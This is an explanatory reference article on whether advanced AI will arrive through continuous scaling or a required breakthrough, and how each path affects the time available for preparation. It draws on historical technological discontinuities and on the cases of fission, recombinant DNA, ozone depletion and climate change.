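# How a continuous path to advanced AI, or a required breakthrough, changes the time available to prepare for it

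## What are the two paths, and what counts as preparation time?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Researchers disagree about how it will come about. Some expect companies to reach it by steadily improving the methods they already use, while others think it needs an idea nobody has had yet. Which group is right affects how long the world has to prepare. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems reliably pursue the aims people intend, need time to develop and check their methods, and governments need time to make rules.

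### How developers build today's AI

Today's leading systems are built around a large language model (LLM), a neural network that developers train on very large amounts of text. A neural network consists of layers of simple processing units, joined by connections whose strengths (the "weights") can be adjusted. In pre-training, the first stage, the network predicts pieces of text. When a prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make similar predictions more accurate. The network learns patterns such as the rules of grammar and the facts of chemistry from billions or trillions of examples, without anyone writing them in. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch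 costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Developers then train the model further. They may show it worked examples of a task, and may also use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and is rewarded for those that score well. The score can come from human judgements or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer. This kind of training has led to "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer and so do more calculation on each question. Next, developers connect the model to tools such as a web browser, so that it can work through a long task as an agent.

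Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system. Scaling means improving AI with more compute, data and money while keeping broadly the same methods. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), splits the growth of the past decade into three factors. Chips have delivered about 1.5 times as much calculation per dollar each year, and companies have raised their spending on hardware about 2.5 times a year. Together, these account for roughly fourfold yearly growth in the compute used for the largest training runs. Better algorithms have also cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 3 a year, mostly through many small changes. Multiplying the three factors gives 11.25, which Genewein and colleagues round down to tenfold yearly growth in "effective" compute. They warn that all three factors are uncertain.

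### Improving a paradigm and replacing it

A paradigm is the basic method by which AI systems learn and work. Today's paradigm is the LLM with further training on top. The field has changed paradigms before. Researchers once wrote rules by hand for machines to follow, but deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on data, has since replaced that approach in most of AI.

On the *continuous path*, steady improvements to today's paradigm lead to AGI. On the path with a *required breakthrough*, AGI needs a new paradigm that nobody has found yet. Much expert opinion lies between these two extremes. Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus that the current approach is not enough for AGI as it stands. For instance, developers freeze a model's weights when training ends, so the model does not keep learning from its work the way an employee does. Large groups of researchers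 are trying to add continual learning, much longer memory and better decision-making in interactive settings. Genewein and colleagues count these additions as evolution of the present paradigm. They reserve the term "paradigm shift" for more dramatic changes, such as completely new architectures or training procedures, whose effects they consider almost impossible to forecast.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, also places the positions along a spectrum. People at one end think scale plus minor improvements will be enough. Others further along think a few targeted inventions within deep learning will be needed, and those at the far end think deep learning has fundamental limits. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and prominent critic of LLMs, wants to replace text prediction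 with systems that learn abstract representations of the world by observing it.

People use the word "paradigm" loosely, which makes some disagreements look larger than they are. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI called models that reason in written steps a "new paradigm". By the definition above, these models belong to the existing paradigm, because they are LLMs with more training and more computation per answer.

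### Timelines and takeoff

*Timelines* are estimates of how long it will take to reach AGI. *Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to superintelligence, which is AI far better than humans at essentially all intellectual work. Timelines and takeoff are easy to confuse because a forecast of AGI in three years and a forecast of upheaval within weeks both sound like "soon".

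In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, described a two-by-two matrix in which AGI comes soon or late and takeoff is slow or fast. He wrote that many at the company thought an early AGI with a slow takeoff was the safest combination, partly because waiting could build up an overhang, a stock of unused capacity (usually hardware) that lets progress jump once something stops holding it back. Ajeya Cotra, in *Not all short timelines are created equal*, suspects that disagreement about takeoff now causes much of the dispute about AI risk. Many people who are not worried expect AGI within a few years but think it will change the physical world only slowly.

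"Slow takeoff" can mislead because people define it differently. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used it for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries. According to Sarma and colleagues, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano uses it for one in which the economy doubles over four years before it first doubles within a single year. That would still be extremely fast by historical standards.

AI Impacts, a research group, calls progress continuous when a new observation fits the trend extrapolated from past data. A discontinuity is a jump well ahead of that trend, measured by how many years the jump would have taken at the old rate. Neither term refers to speed. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, it is a thousand times larger after three years, with no discontinuity. Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023) similarly argues that takeoff could last less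 than a year without any sudden kink in progress. Scott Alexander's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* (2023) compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep.

A path can also be long but end abruptly. Steven Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), guesses that AGI is probably 5 to 25 years away and will come from a new paradigm, which will go from seeming irrelevant to superintelligence in two years at most.

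OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it used to picture AGI as a single discontinuous moment, when the only way to practice for it would be to treat weak systems with outsized caution. It now pictures a series of increasingly useful systems, and plans to make each one safe by learning from the one before. *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit critical of the race to superintelligence, objects that this confuses "on trend" with "slow and gradual". Being able to predict a trend gives little comfort if it leads to drastic change soon. OpenAI itself expects the transformation to begin within a few years, and expects the world after AGI to differ from today's more than today's differs from that of the 1500s.

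Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), makes separate assumptions about the paradigm, continuity and speed of AI progress. It assumes that leading systems will stay within the current paradigm for the foreseeable future, and that capability will not jump sharply while compute and research effort grow smoothly. It also assumes that AI could speed up AI research and so set off accelerating growth. DeepMind is therefore planning for a path that is continuous and may be fast.

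### What has to be ready

Some of the preparation is technical. Alignment methods have to work on whichever kind of AI turns out to be dangerous, and tests have to reveal harmful abilities or unwanted aims before a company releases a model. Companies need enough security to stop a thief from copying a trained model, and the operators of power grids and hospitals need software that can withstand AI-assisted attacks.

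The rest of the preparation is political. A law has to give an agency the authority to inspect dangerous systems and stop them, and the agency needs staff who understand what they are inspecting. International agreements also matter, because a country that slows down alone may let another take the lead.

A few of these steps are quick. A company can hold back a finished model at a day's notice, as OpenAI at first did with its early language model GPT-2. Much of the rest is hard to speed up, even with generous funding, partly because evidence arrives slowly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may adopt useless or harmful measures, while those that wait for proof leave people exposed in the meantime. New tests also take time to check. According to the same report, a system's test results before release do not reliably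 predict how it will behave in real use, so people can trust a new test only after comparing its results with experience.

*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* (2023), an essay that sets out the case for OpenAI's preferred combination, points out that governments and international bodies need time to draft, approve and implement new measures. Many preparation tasks also depend on one another. A law that requires a safety test is of little use until a working test exists, and countries are unlikely to sign a treaty whose terms they cannot verify. Adding staff does not remove the wait between steps. Sarma and colleagues concede that, on the shortest credible timelines, many of the research investments and institutional preparations they discuss would not mature in time to be useful.

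Early work can also go to waste if the AI paradigm changes. OpenAI describes lessons from earlier models or different training methods as "useful but not definitive" for future paradigms. But Sarma and colleagues expect some things to last through a change of paradigm because they don't depend on one technical design: the expertise to evaluate systems, the means to track trends, and the forums in which countries coordinate.

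### Counting usable time

People draw opposite conclusions from the idea that AGI needs a breakthrough. Many infer that there is plenty of time. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites LeCun, who expects AGI to take years if not decades, and the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng, who has put it many decades away. For the most sceptical position on their spectrum, Sarma and colleagues give a date in the 2050s or later, and the advice they attach to it includes avoiding the costs of overpreparation. (Alexander disputes the premise in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), on the ground that the next paradigm could arrive within a few years.)

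Others infer that there will be no warning. If the dangerous kind of AI does not exist yet, nobody can test it or point to it in a parliamentary hearing, and by the time it impresses anyone it may be close to superintelligence. Byrnes concludes that people must prepare while the new paradigm is still obscure.

Both camps could be right about the calendar, since a long quiet wait can end in a short emergency. To compare the two paths one has to decide what a quiet year is worth. The bookkeeping for this is the present reference's own device, not an established measure:

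**usable lead time = notice + carry-over × earlier years**

*Notice* is the time between when a dangerous kind of AI becomes recognisable and when it becomes dangerous. It differs from takeoff because it can begin well before AGI. The *earlier years* are those between today and the start of notice. *Carry-over* is the share of earlier safety work that still applies to the AI that turns out to matter, from 0 (none of it) to 1 (all of it). Years of notice count in full as preparation time, because people can then study the right kind of system and show it to others, while earlier years count only in proportion to their carry-over.

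The numbers in this example are invented:

| | Continuous path | Required breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Years until AI is dangerous | 4 | 12 |
| Notice | 3 | 1 |
| Earlier years | 1 | 11 |
| Carry-over | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Usable lead time | 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 3.6 | 1 + 0.2 × 11 = 3.2 |

The breakthrough takes three times as long to arrive but leaves slightly less usable time than the continuous path. Small changes in the assumptions can reverse this order. With the other figures fixed, the two paths give equal usable time when carry-over to the new paradigm is 2.6 ÷ 11, or about 0.24. At a carry-over of 0.6, the same as on the continuous path, the breakthrough case would have 7.6 usable years, and at zero it would have one. The continuous case has only one earlier year to discount, so its total stays between 3 and 4 years whatever the carry-over. If people recognized the new paradigm two years before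 it became dangerous instead of one, the breakthrough case would rise from 3.2 to 4.0 usable years, more than the continuous case.

The 2023 essay on short timelines presented the related argument that time during takeoff is more valuable than time before it, for both safety research and regulation, so reaching AGI sooner could be worthwhile if it made takeoff longer. One reader commented that, for alignment research, time in takeoff is ten times as valuable as time beforehand. That roughly corresponds to a carry-over of 0.1, which would cut the breakthrough case to 2.1 years. The figure is one person's guess, and nobody has measured it. Any single value also averages over very different kinds of preparation, from a training technique that may be useless on a new architecture to a trained inspector who can learn the new architecture.

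The formula leaves out how much work people get done in a year. Eleven quiet years might let the field train many times more alignment researchers than it has now, or interest and funding might decline. Three years of notice on the continuous path could be unusually productive if AI systems did much of the safety research, or nearly useless if everyone qualified to do it were busy keeping up with competitors.

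## How often has technology jumped ahead of its trend?

A technology's trend gives people some idea of when to be ready for it, so a jump ahead of that trend leaves them fewer years to prepare than they expected. From at least 2015 to 2019, AI Impacts looked for such jumps in fields ranging from pyramid building to particle accelerators, to help judge how likely one is in AI. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports the group's findings.

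### Measuring a jump in years

Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new design now reaches 800. At the old rate the extra 200 units would have taken 100 years, but only 5 have passed, so the design arrived 95 years early. The example comes from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), and the general rule is:

**size of jump = (new record − old record) ÷ past yearly progress − years since the old record**

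When a record grows by a steady percentage instead of a steady amount, the same calculation works with logarithms. The past rate involves some judgement, because a researcher decided what shape each trend had and when a new period of growth had begun (AI Impacts, 2019). The rule subtracts the years that have passed, so a record that stands still for a century and then makes up all the missing progress at once does not count as a jump.

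The group calls a jump "substantial" if it is worth at least 10 years of progress on the earlier trend, and "large" if it is worth at least 100. A jump is "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point obviously departs from it.

### Ten large jumps in 38 trends

AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found ten events that caused large, robust jumps:

| Event | What jumped | Years ahead of trend |
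|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
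| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of travel across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

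Another 53 events produced smaller or less certain jumps. Five were robust jumps of between 10 and 100 years. The other 48 departed from trends so noisy or sparse that the jumps were not clearly remarkable.

On average, a trend had about a 0.1% chance of a large, robust jump in any one year, or roughly 1% over a decade. But each jump was so big that about 14% of all progress came in such jumps. Grace puts the chance that a given level of progress arrived in such a jump at around 14%. This figure is arguably more relevant to AGI than the annual chance, because the question is whether AI will pass one particular level, human ability, by a jump or by ordinary progress.

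### What made the jumps possible

Over about a thousand years, explosives improved from roughly half the power of TNT, by weight, to about twice. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Nuclear fission releases energy stored in the nucleus of the atom, which is far greater than the energy that older explosives release from the chemical bonds between atoms.

Fission also has a threshold. When a nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that can split other nuclei. The reaction dies out if each split causes, on average, slightly less than one more, and grows if it causes slightly more than one. A bomb therefore needs a critical mass of material. Grace adds that the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, cost about $23 billion in 2018 money. It also seems that by the time people understood such a weapon was possible, it was already worth pursuing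 on a huge scale.

The Manhattan Project's physicists had a theory that let them calculate much of what an atomic bomb would do before they built one. A reader's comment on *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, a 2021 debate among AI researchers, contrasts this with the steam engine. Thomas Savery invented the first commercial steam engine in 1698, 126 years before Sadi Carnot described the ideal cycle for a heat engine, and the early machines wasted most of their fuel. The first version of a new AI paradigm might already be strong if it came with a theory as good as the physicists' was, but would be more likely to be weak if researchers found the paradigm by trial and error.

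Whether a technology jumped ahead of its trend also depends on what one measures. Nuclear weapons were not clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same amount of destruction, though AI Impacts considers its evidence on cost weak.

The speed of transatlantic travel jumped in 1919, although aircraft had improved fairly steadily. Passenger liners had been getting slightly faster for about eighty years when John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across in a modified bomber. They took around 16 hours and averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. The Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane flew at only about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average for an ocean liner in 1909. If it could have flown the roughly 1,600 miles needed to cross the Atlantic, it would have been about six years ahead of the ships, too little to count as a jump. But its range was far too short. Aircraft speeds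 rose for sixteen years without affecting the transatlantic record, and all of that improvement showed up at once when aircraft could fly far enough.

The intercontinental missile crossed a similar threshold in 1957, with the first successful test of the Soviet R-7. The shortest time for sending a weapon between Moscow and New York fell from around 14 hours to around 24 minutes. A ballistic missile coasts without power for most of its flight, so it must go fast to go far. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, the ground speed of a projectile launched at 45 degrees is √(gR/2), where g is the acceleration due to gravity and R is the distance it travels. For 1,600 miles this is about 7,000 knots, compared with 288 knots for the record-holding aircraft of 1945.

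Any missile that could cross the ocean was therefore bound to break the speed record by a wide margin. Grace points out that someone watching rocket speeds climb faster than aircraft speeds could plausibly have predicted this. They could not have predicted it from the record for ocean crossings. In AI, the equivalent would be an ability that improves steadily but is useless until it reaches some minimum reliability. Tests could show that ability improving while its effects on the world were still too small to see.

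Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough, passed what looked like a natural temperature limit. Physicists discovered the first one in 1911, when they found that mercury superconducts at 4.2 kelvin (4.2 degrees above absolute zero). Later discoveries raised the record by about 0.41 kelvin a year. Physicists thought a successful 1957 theory ruled out superconduction above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that worked at around that temperature. It was surprising mainly for its composition, and was only 26 years ahead of the trend. The following year a related ceramic, YBa2Cu3O7, worked at over 90 kelvin.

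This case is the closest to a required breakthrough. The first member of the new family beat the old record only modestly, and another roughly tripled it a year later. The discovery's immediate performance therefore showed little of its importance.

### Famous inventions that did not jump

Many famous inventions stayed close to their trends. US deaths from syphilis fell steeply around the time penicillin arrived, but the fastest drop came slightly before doctors could plausibly have been using it widely. The drug it replaced was already fairly effective, though terrible to take. AlexNet, a neural network that made important progress in image recognition in 2012, was only a few years ahead of the trend in earlier results from the same contest. That trend covered just two years, so it is weak evidence either way. Chess programs improved so evenly between 1984 and 2018 that a point in 2008,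 four years ahead of the trend, stands out.

An invention can also matter mostly because it changes the speed of later progress. European book production doubled every 104 years before the printing press and every 43 years after it, although the immediate jump was no more remarkable than others in nearby centuries.

Sharp changes in a technology's rate of progress often coincide with jumps. Grace counts 15 trends with such changes, and in 14 of them at least one change coincided with a jump. After the discovery of YBa2Cu3O7, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, about fourteen times as fast as before. Grace describes the pattern as a quick observation that needs checking, and it has exceptions. After the great pyramids, nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. If the pattern holds for AI, people would lose the years a jump skipped and also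 have less time to prepare for each later advance.

### How far the figures apply to AI

AI Impacts gathered around ninety suggestions of possible jumps by asking people online, offering a bounty and searching for images of abrupt graphs. It expects this method skewed its collection heavily towards jumps, and treats its rates as a loose upper bound for similar technologies.

Substantial jumps were also more common in trends that tracked what AI Impacts calls product features, such as the size of a ship, which are desirable but not the main point of the product. The 16 feature trends averaged 4.6 substantial jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 trends. Six trends came closer to measuring a product's overall performance, and AI Impacts found no large jumps in any of them. This is mildly reassuring about the risk of a jump in AI's general usefulness, but less so about a single dangerous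 skill, which might behave more like a feature.

Measuring jumps in years also makes them look rarer in fast-moving fields. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a 10-year jump would mean a ten-billion-fold gain, and a 100-year jump is hardly imaginable. A three-year jump would not appear in AI Impacts' count of substantial jumps, but it could still use up all the notice in the continuous case of the earlier worked example. The historical record is therefore better evidence against a very large jump than against one just big enough to upset people's plans.

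Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology. After reading mainly their Wikipedia entries, Sempere judged that 19 had plausibly had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not. Twelve of the discontinuities, or 24% of the sample, were "big". Sempere guessed that a third of these, or 4 of the 50 technologies, would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, and rounded this to a 10% chance that a technology ever has a large, robust jump. Sempere estimated the yearly chance of such a jump at about 1% for technologies that have one at some point, or 0.1% for technologies overall.

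This matches AI Impacts' rate, but the agreement depends heavily on the guess of one third. Some of the individual verdicts are also doubtful. In the comments on *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, where Sempere posted the full list, one reader rejected the suggestion that Gutenberg had built on Chinese printing, and Sempere marked it as probably wrong. Others disputed the inclusion of the MOSFET, the type of transistor used in integrated circuits. It was at first slower and less reliable than its rival, and the amount of computing a dollar could buy kept growing at about the same rate when it appeared.

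A more basic objection is that Sempere's figures cover a technology's whole history. The safety researcher Rohin Shah found 24% reasonable for a jump at any point in that history, but thought a jump around human-level AI was much less likely, partly because so many people are already working on AI. Sempere, by contrast, tentatively raised the estimate for AI to 30%, at about 2% a year, but admitted that the adjustment was not principled.

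### When a slightly worse version comes first

Paul Christiano argues that jumps are unusual because it is usually easier to make a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. If many people are trying, and the worse version is almost as valuable, somebody will make it first, and the better version will then be a small improvement on it. He expects this to hold most strongly in important industries, where large rewards attract more people, who use up the easy gains.

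Most of the exceptions to this argument lack one of its conditions. Few people wanted a ship like the *Great Eastern*, which was about five times as heavy as any before it, never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years. The Paris Gun may have fired its shells so high because the German army wanted to frighten Parisians and would accept a small payload and poor accuracy, a trade-off that had not appealed to other gunners. In aviation and rocketry, plenty of worse versions existed, but a machine that could fly only halfway across the Atlantic was useless to someone who needed to cross it. Similarly, a bomb with too little uranium for a chain reaction would not work as a nuclear weapon at all.

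Christiano thinks a jump as large as the one nuclear weapons made is the most that is plausible for AI, and that the nuclear jump looks much smaller when measured by destruction per dollar.

High-temperature superconductors are not really an exception to Christiano's argument that a worse version comes first, but the worse version came only a year earlier. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, objects that knowing a weaker version will come first does not tell anyone how long it will stay weak. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, there was a reactor that almost could, but that gave nobody useful time to prepare.

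Yudkowsky also doubts that heavy investment in a field guarantees that many people will be working on the approach that succeeds. When the Wright brothers built their aeroplane, most transport spending was going elsewhere. This objection is weaker on the continuous path, where several well-funded companies are improving the same kind of AI and each would profit from even a slightly worse version. If AGI needs a breakthrough, those companies may be pursuing the wrong approach while a handful of people work on the right one. Christiano replies that innovations usually start small and attract an industry before they have much impact. How much notice that would give depends on how long the new approach takes to become powerful after it first works. Aircraft took sixteen years to go from the Wrights' first flight to a non-stop Atlantic crossing, while the new superconductors took one year to far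 exceed the old record.

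## How much notice did past technologies give?

Dangerous technologies are a better guide than superconductors to how much notice people get and how they use it, because nobody needed to prepare for a better superconductor. Nuclear fission and recombinant DNA (DNA that researchers splice together from different species) were breakthroughs, while damage to the ozone layer and climate change built up over decades as industries grew.

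| | Nuclear fission | Recombinant DNA | Ozone-destroying chemicals | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First idea | 1933 | 1971 | 1974 | 1896 |
| Proof | 1938–39 | 1973 | 1985 | Rise in carbon dioxide measured by 1960 |
| First serious use or harm | 1945 | No known harm | 1985 | No clear date |
| First effective rule | 1968 | 1976, after a voluntary pause in 1974 | 1987 | First treaty in 1992, but carbon dioxide is still rising |
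| From idea to rule | 35 years | 5 years | 13 years | 96 years to the first treaty |
| From proof to rule | About 30 years | 3 years | 2 years | About 32 years to the first treaty |

The "first idea" for fission and recombinant DNA is the idea for the technology itself. For the ozone layer and the climate, it is the idea that ordinary products and fuels could harm them. Whether a rule was effective is partly a matter of opinion. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty limited the spread of nuclear weapons but did not stop the United States and the Soviet Union from building more.

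### Fission: under seven years from discovery to bomb

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the world's leading nuclear physicist, called talk of using atomic energy with the knowledge of the day "moonshine" (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, *Nuclear Fission*, 1986). The same month Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, thought of a way to do it with a chain reaction in an element whose atoms each release two neutrons when hit by one.

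Szilard patented the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1934 and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, leading British physicists were unimpressed and thought the chain reaction unworkable, and they were right about the versions Szilard had in mind. He had not found an element that would behave as he needed. He later recalled giving up and writing to ask the British Admiralty to withdraw the patent, but he learned of the discovery of fission before the letter arrived.

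Chemists in Berlin split uranium in December 1938. Szilard's five-year head start had produced little usable physics, but his secrecy plan was still useful, and he revived it almost unchanged. In the usable-time formula, notice began with fission, and the secrecy plan counts as earlier work that carried over.

By mid-March 1939, teams in New York and Paris had each found that splitting uranium releases neutrons, which made a chain reaction look possible. Szilard and his friends asked other physicists to delay publishing. They persuaded the team at Columbia University, a group in Washington, the editor of the main American physics journal and two prominent British physicists. Niels Bohr also agreed, though he doubted the plan would work.

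Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused, for several reasons that Weart lists. Joliot believed in open science, and the team doubted that everyone would keep to such an unusual pact. They feared losing credit, and with it the money to develop nuclear power. A press report had also misled them into thinking that the Americans had already let the secret out. The team did not expect anyone to build a bomb for many years.

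On 22 April 1939 *Nature* published a French estimate that each fission released three to four neutrons. Two days later a pair of German chemists wrote to their War Office about a possible explosive. By 29 April Germany had held an official conference on uranium and Britain was trying to buy up Belgian stocks.

In spring 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a few kilograms of the rare isotope uranium-235 would be enough for an atomic bomb. Most experts at the time thought a bomb impractical because they assumed it would need tons of natural uranium. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, about five years after the calculation and six years and eight months after the discovery of fission.

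Szilard's campaign had some success. By mid-1940 American physicists were vetting each other's fission papers and holding back the sensitive ones. They kept secret a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it a suitable moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor so that the chain reaction can keep going. German scientists wrongly concluded that carbon was unsuitable and turned to heavy hydrogen, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing the carbon result might conceivably have changed the course of the war. MIRI's *New report* (2015), a summary of a study by Katja Grace, however, concludes that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project on average, but may have mattered little because that project fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

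Governments had more than six years' notice of the atomic bomb and spent most of that time building it. Newspapers discussed atomic bombs openly in 1939, but wartime secrecy then hid the project from nearly everyone who might have planned for its consequences. Negotiations over international control had to wait until the war ended. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which it would hand its weapons programme over to an international authority once controls were in place. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested its own bomb in 1949. Five countries had nuclear weapons by the time the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968.

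### Recombinant DNA: rules before any known harm

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to combine bacterial genes with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. That June Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, phoned Berg to object that the virus's genes could end up in *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg could not be sure the work was safe, so he put that part of it on hold.

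By the summer of 1973 other researchers had put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, where it worked and replicated. Scientists at a conference that summer asked the US National Academy of Sciences to respond. In July 1974 Berg and his colleagues published a letter calling for a pause. According to TIME's *DOOMSDAY*, the pause covered only the experiments they thought most dangerous, such as those involving animal tumour viruses. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that every researcher observed the pause.

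About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed, though not unanimously, that research could resume under strict rules. In July 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued guidelines that matched the precautions to the risk. The safest work needed only ordinary laboratory practice, while the most dangerous required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out. Some experiments also had to use bacteria weakened so that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

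Legislators proposed controls, but none became law. The NIH could enforce its guidelines without a law because it paid for most of the research and could withdraw the money. It may also have helped that the NIH issued the guidelines before there was much of an industry to oppose them. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique during the pause, and the biotechnology company Genentech began in 1976.

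The fast response did not prevent a political fight. In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), Donald Fredrickson, who ran the NIH when it issued the guidelines, describes about five years of recriminations, including angry town meetings and attempts to stop the research in court.

Experience soon showed that the risks were minimal, and regulators relaxed some of the rules. The case shows that scientists can prepare quickly for a breakthrough, but it doesn't show that their precautions would have contained a serious danger. The legal scholar Edward Parson allows in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that the risk assessments may have been partly a ritual and that everyone may have been lucky.

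### The ozone layer and the climate

Manufacturers had used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators and later in spray cans for decades before anyone suspected that the chemicals damaged the atmosphere. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorine from CFCs destroys the ozone high in the atmosphere that protects people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but many other uses continued.

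In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone above Antarctica was disappearing each spring. Emissions had built up gradually, but the damage was sudden enough to surprise researchers, whose models had not predicted such a hole. Countries signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, two years after that report and thirteen years after the hypothesis that CFCs could destroy ozone. They initially agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs, and later strengthened the treaty to phase them out.

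The Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by several degrees. Continuous measurements began in Hawaii in 1958, when the concentration was about 315 parts per million. Governments signed a framework treaty in 1992, set targets for richer countries at Kyoto in 1997, and agreed in Paris in 2015 that each country would set its own. The concentration has kept rising throughout and has passed 420 parts per million.

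Earlier warning from scientists about climate change would probably not have helped much. Parson points out that politicians took up the issue two to three decades after scientists had shown that the change could be large. He blames most of the later "controversy" on people with a material or ideological interest in avoiding controls.

### Why the responses differed

Having few experts in the field made it easier to agree on restraint over recombinant DNA, but it was not enough for fission. In early 1939 only the Paris and Columbia teams were running the crucial kind of neutron experiment, and one refusal still defeated the agreement to withhold results. Berg's colleagues shared a funder and had no enemy army to worry about, whereas Szilard was trying to keep results from Germany while persuading scientists in several other countries to trust one another.

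Wartime rivalry helped preparation by making scientists more willing to keep secrets. Many American physicists found the idea of censoring themselves offensive in 1939, but they were willing to do it in 1940. Rivalry also hindered preparation because it gave each government a strong reason to build the atomic bomb first, which made it harder for opposing sides to agree on limits.

CFCs and fossil fuels differed mainly in how hard they were to replace. A few chemical companies made most CFCs and could also sell the substitutes, and spray-can makers could quickly switch to other propellants. But fossil fuels supplied most of the world's energy, so cutting them imposed costs on almost every industry and household, and threatened companies and regions that had nothing comparable to sell.

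Four cases can't show which of these differences mattered most, because there are about as many explanations as outcomes. They also can't show how often people prepare in time, because they are famous partly for how they turned out. They can only disprove simple rules. Climate change shows that a slow, visible build-up does not guarantee preparation. Recombinant DNA shows that people sometimes act soon after a breakthrough, though it is weaker evidence because the danger turned out to be small.

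### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described why a technology is hard to control at any stage. Early on, when changing course would be easy, nobody knows enough about the harm to justify it. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. By then companies have invested in the technology, customers depend on it, and both have reasons to resist change.

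Szilard faced the first half of this dilemma in 1935, when he wanted to restrict research on a chain reaction that nobody could show was possible. Campaigners against CFCs faced the second half, because millions of homes had refrigerators by the time anyone understood the harm. Collingridge's remedies included keeping several technical options open and avoiding systems built from a few very large units, so that decision-makers could correct mistakes they had not foreseen.

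Parson compares the dilemma with later experience and finds it real but often manageable, because knowledge and control do not always move in opposite directions. With recombinant DNA, researchers knew little about the risk but had strong control over the work. Civil aviation is complex, but a limited number of competent organisations run it, with backups at many levels. Parson also finds that new kinds of harm cause more trouble than new technologies. If regulators understand how a pollutant harms people, they can control it even when it comes from an unfamiliar machine.

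That makes AI a hard case on either path. Parson lists it among technologies so loosely defined that a single name covers many different activities and risks. A rule for "AI" can easily cover harmless uses while missing dangerous ones. Even a familiar kind of model might also have a dangerous ability that causes harm in a way nobody has studied.

On the continuous path, people learn more about AI every year by using it, but more businesses also come to depend on it, so rules that would have been easy to introduce early on become difficult. Extra notice is useful only if governments act before this added difficulty outweighs the benefit of what they have learned.

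A required breakthrough might restart the process, since a new paradigm would at first have few users and defenders. If it came from a small, publicly funded group, a funder could set safety conditions as the NIH did. But it would be hard to know which obscure idea to regulate. Szilard's 1935 proposal looked much like many other speculative ideas that never worked, and restricting all of them would have held back a lot of harmless physics.

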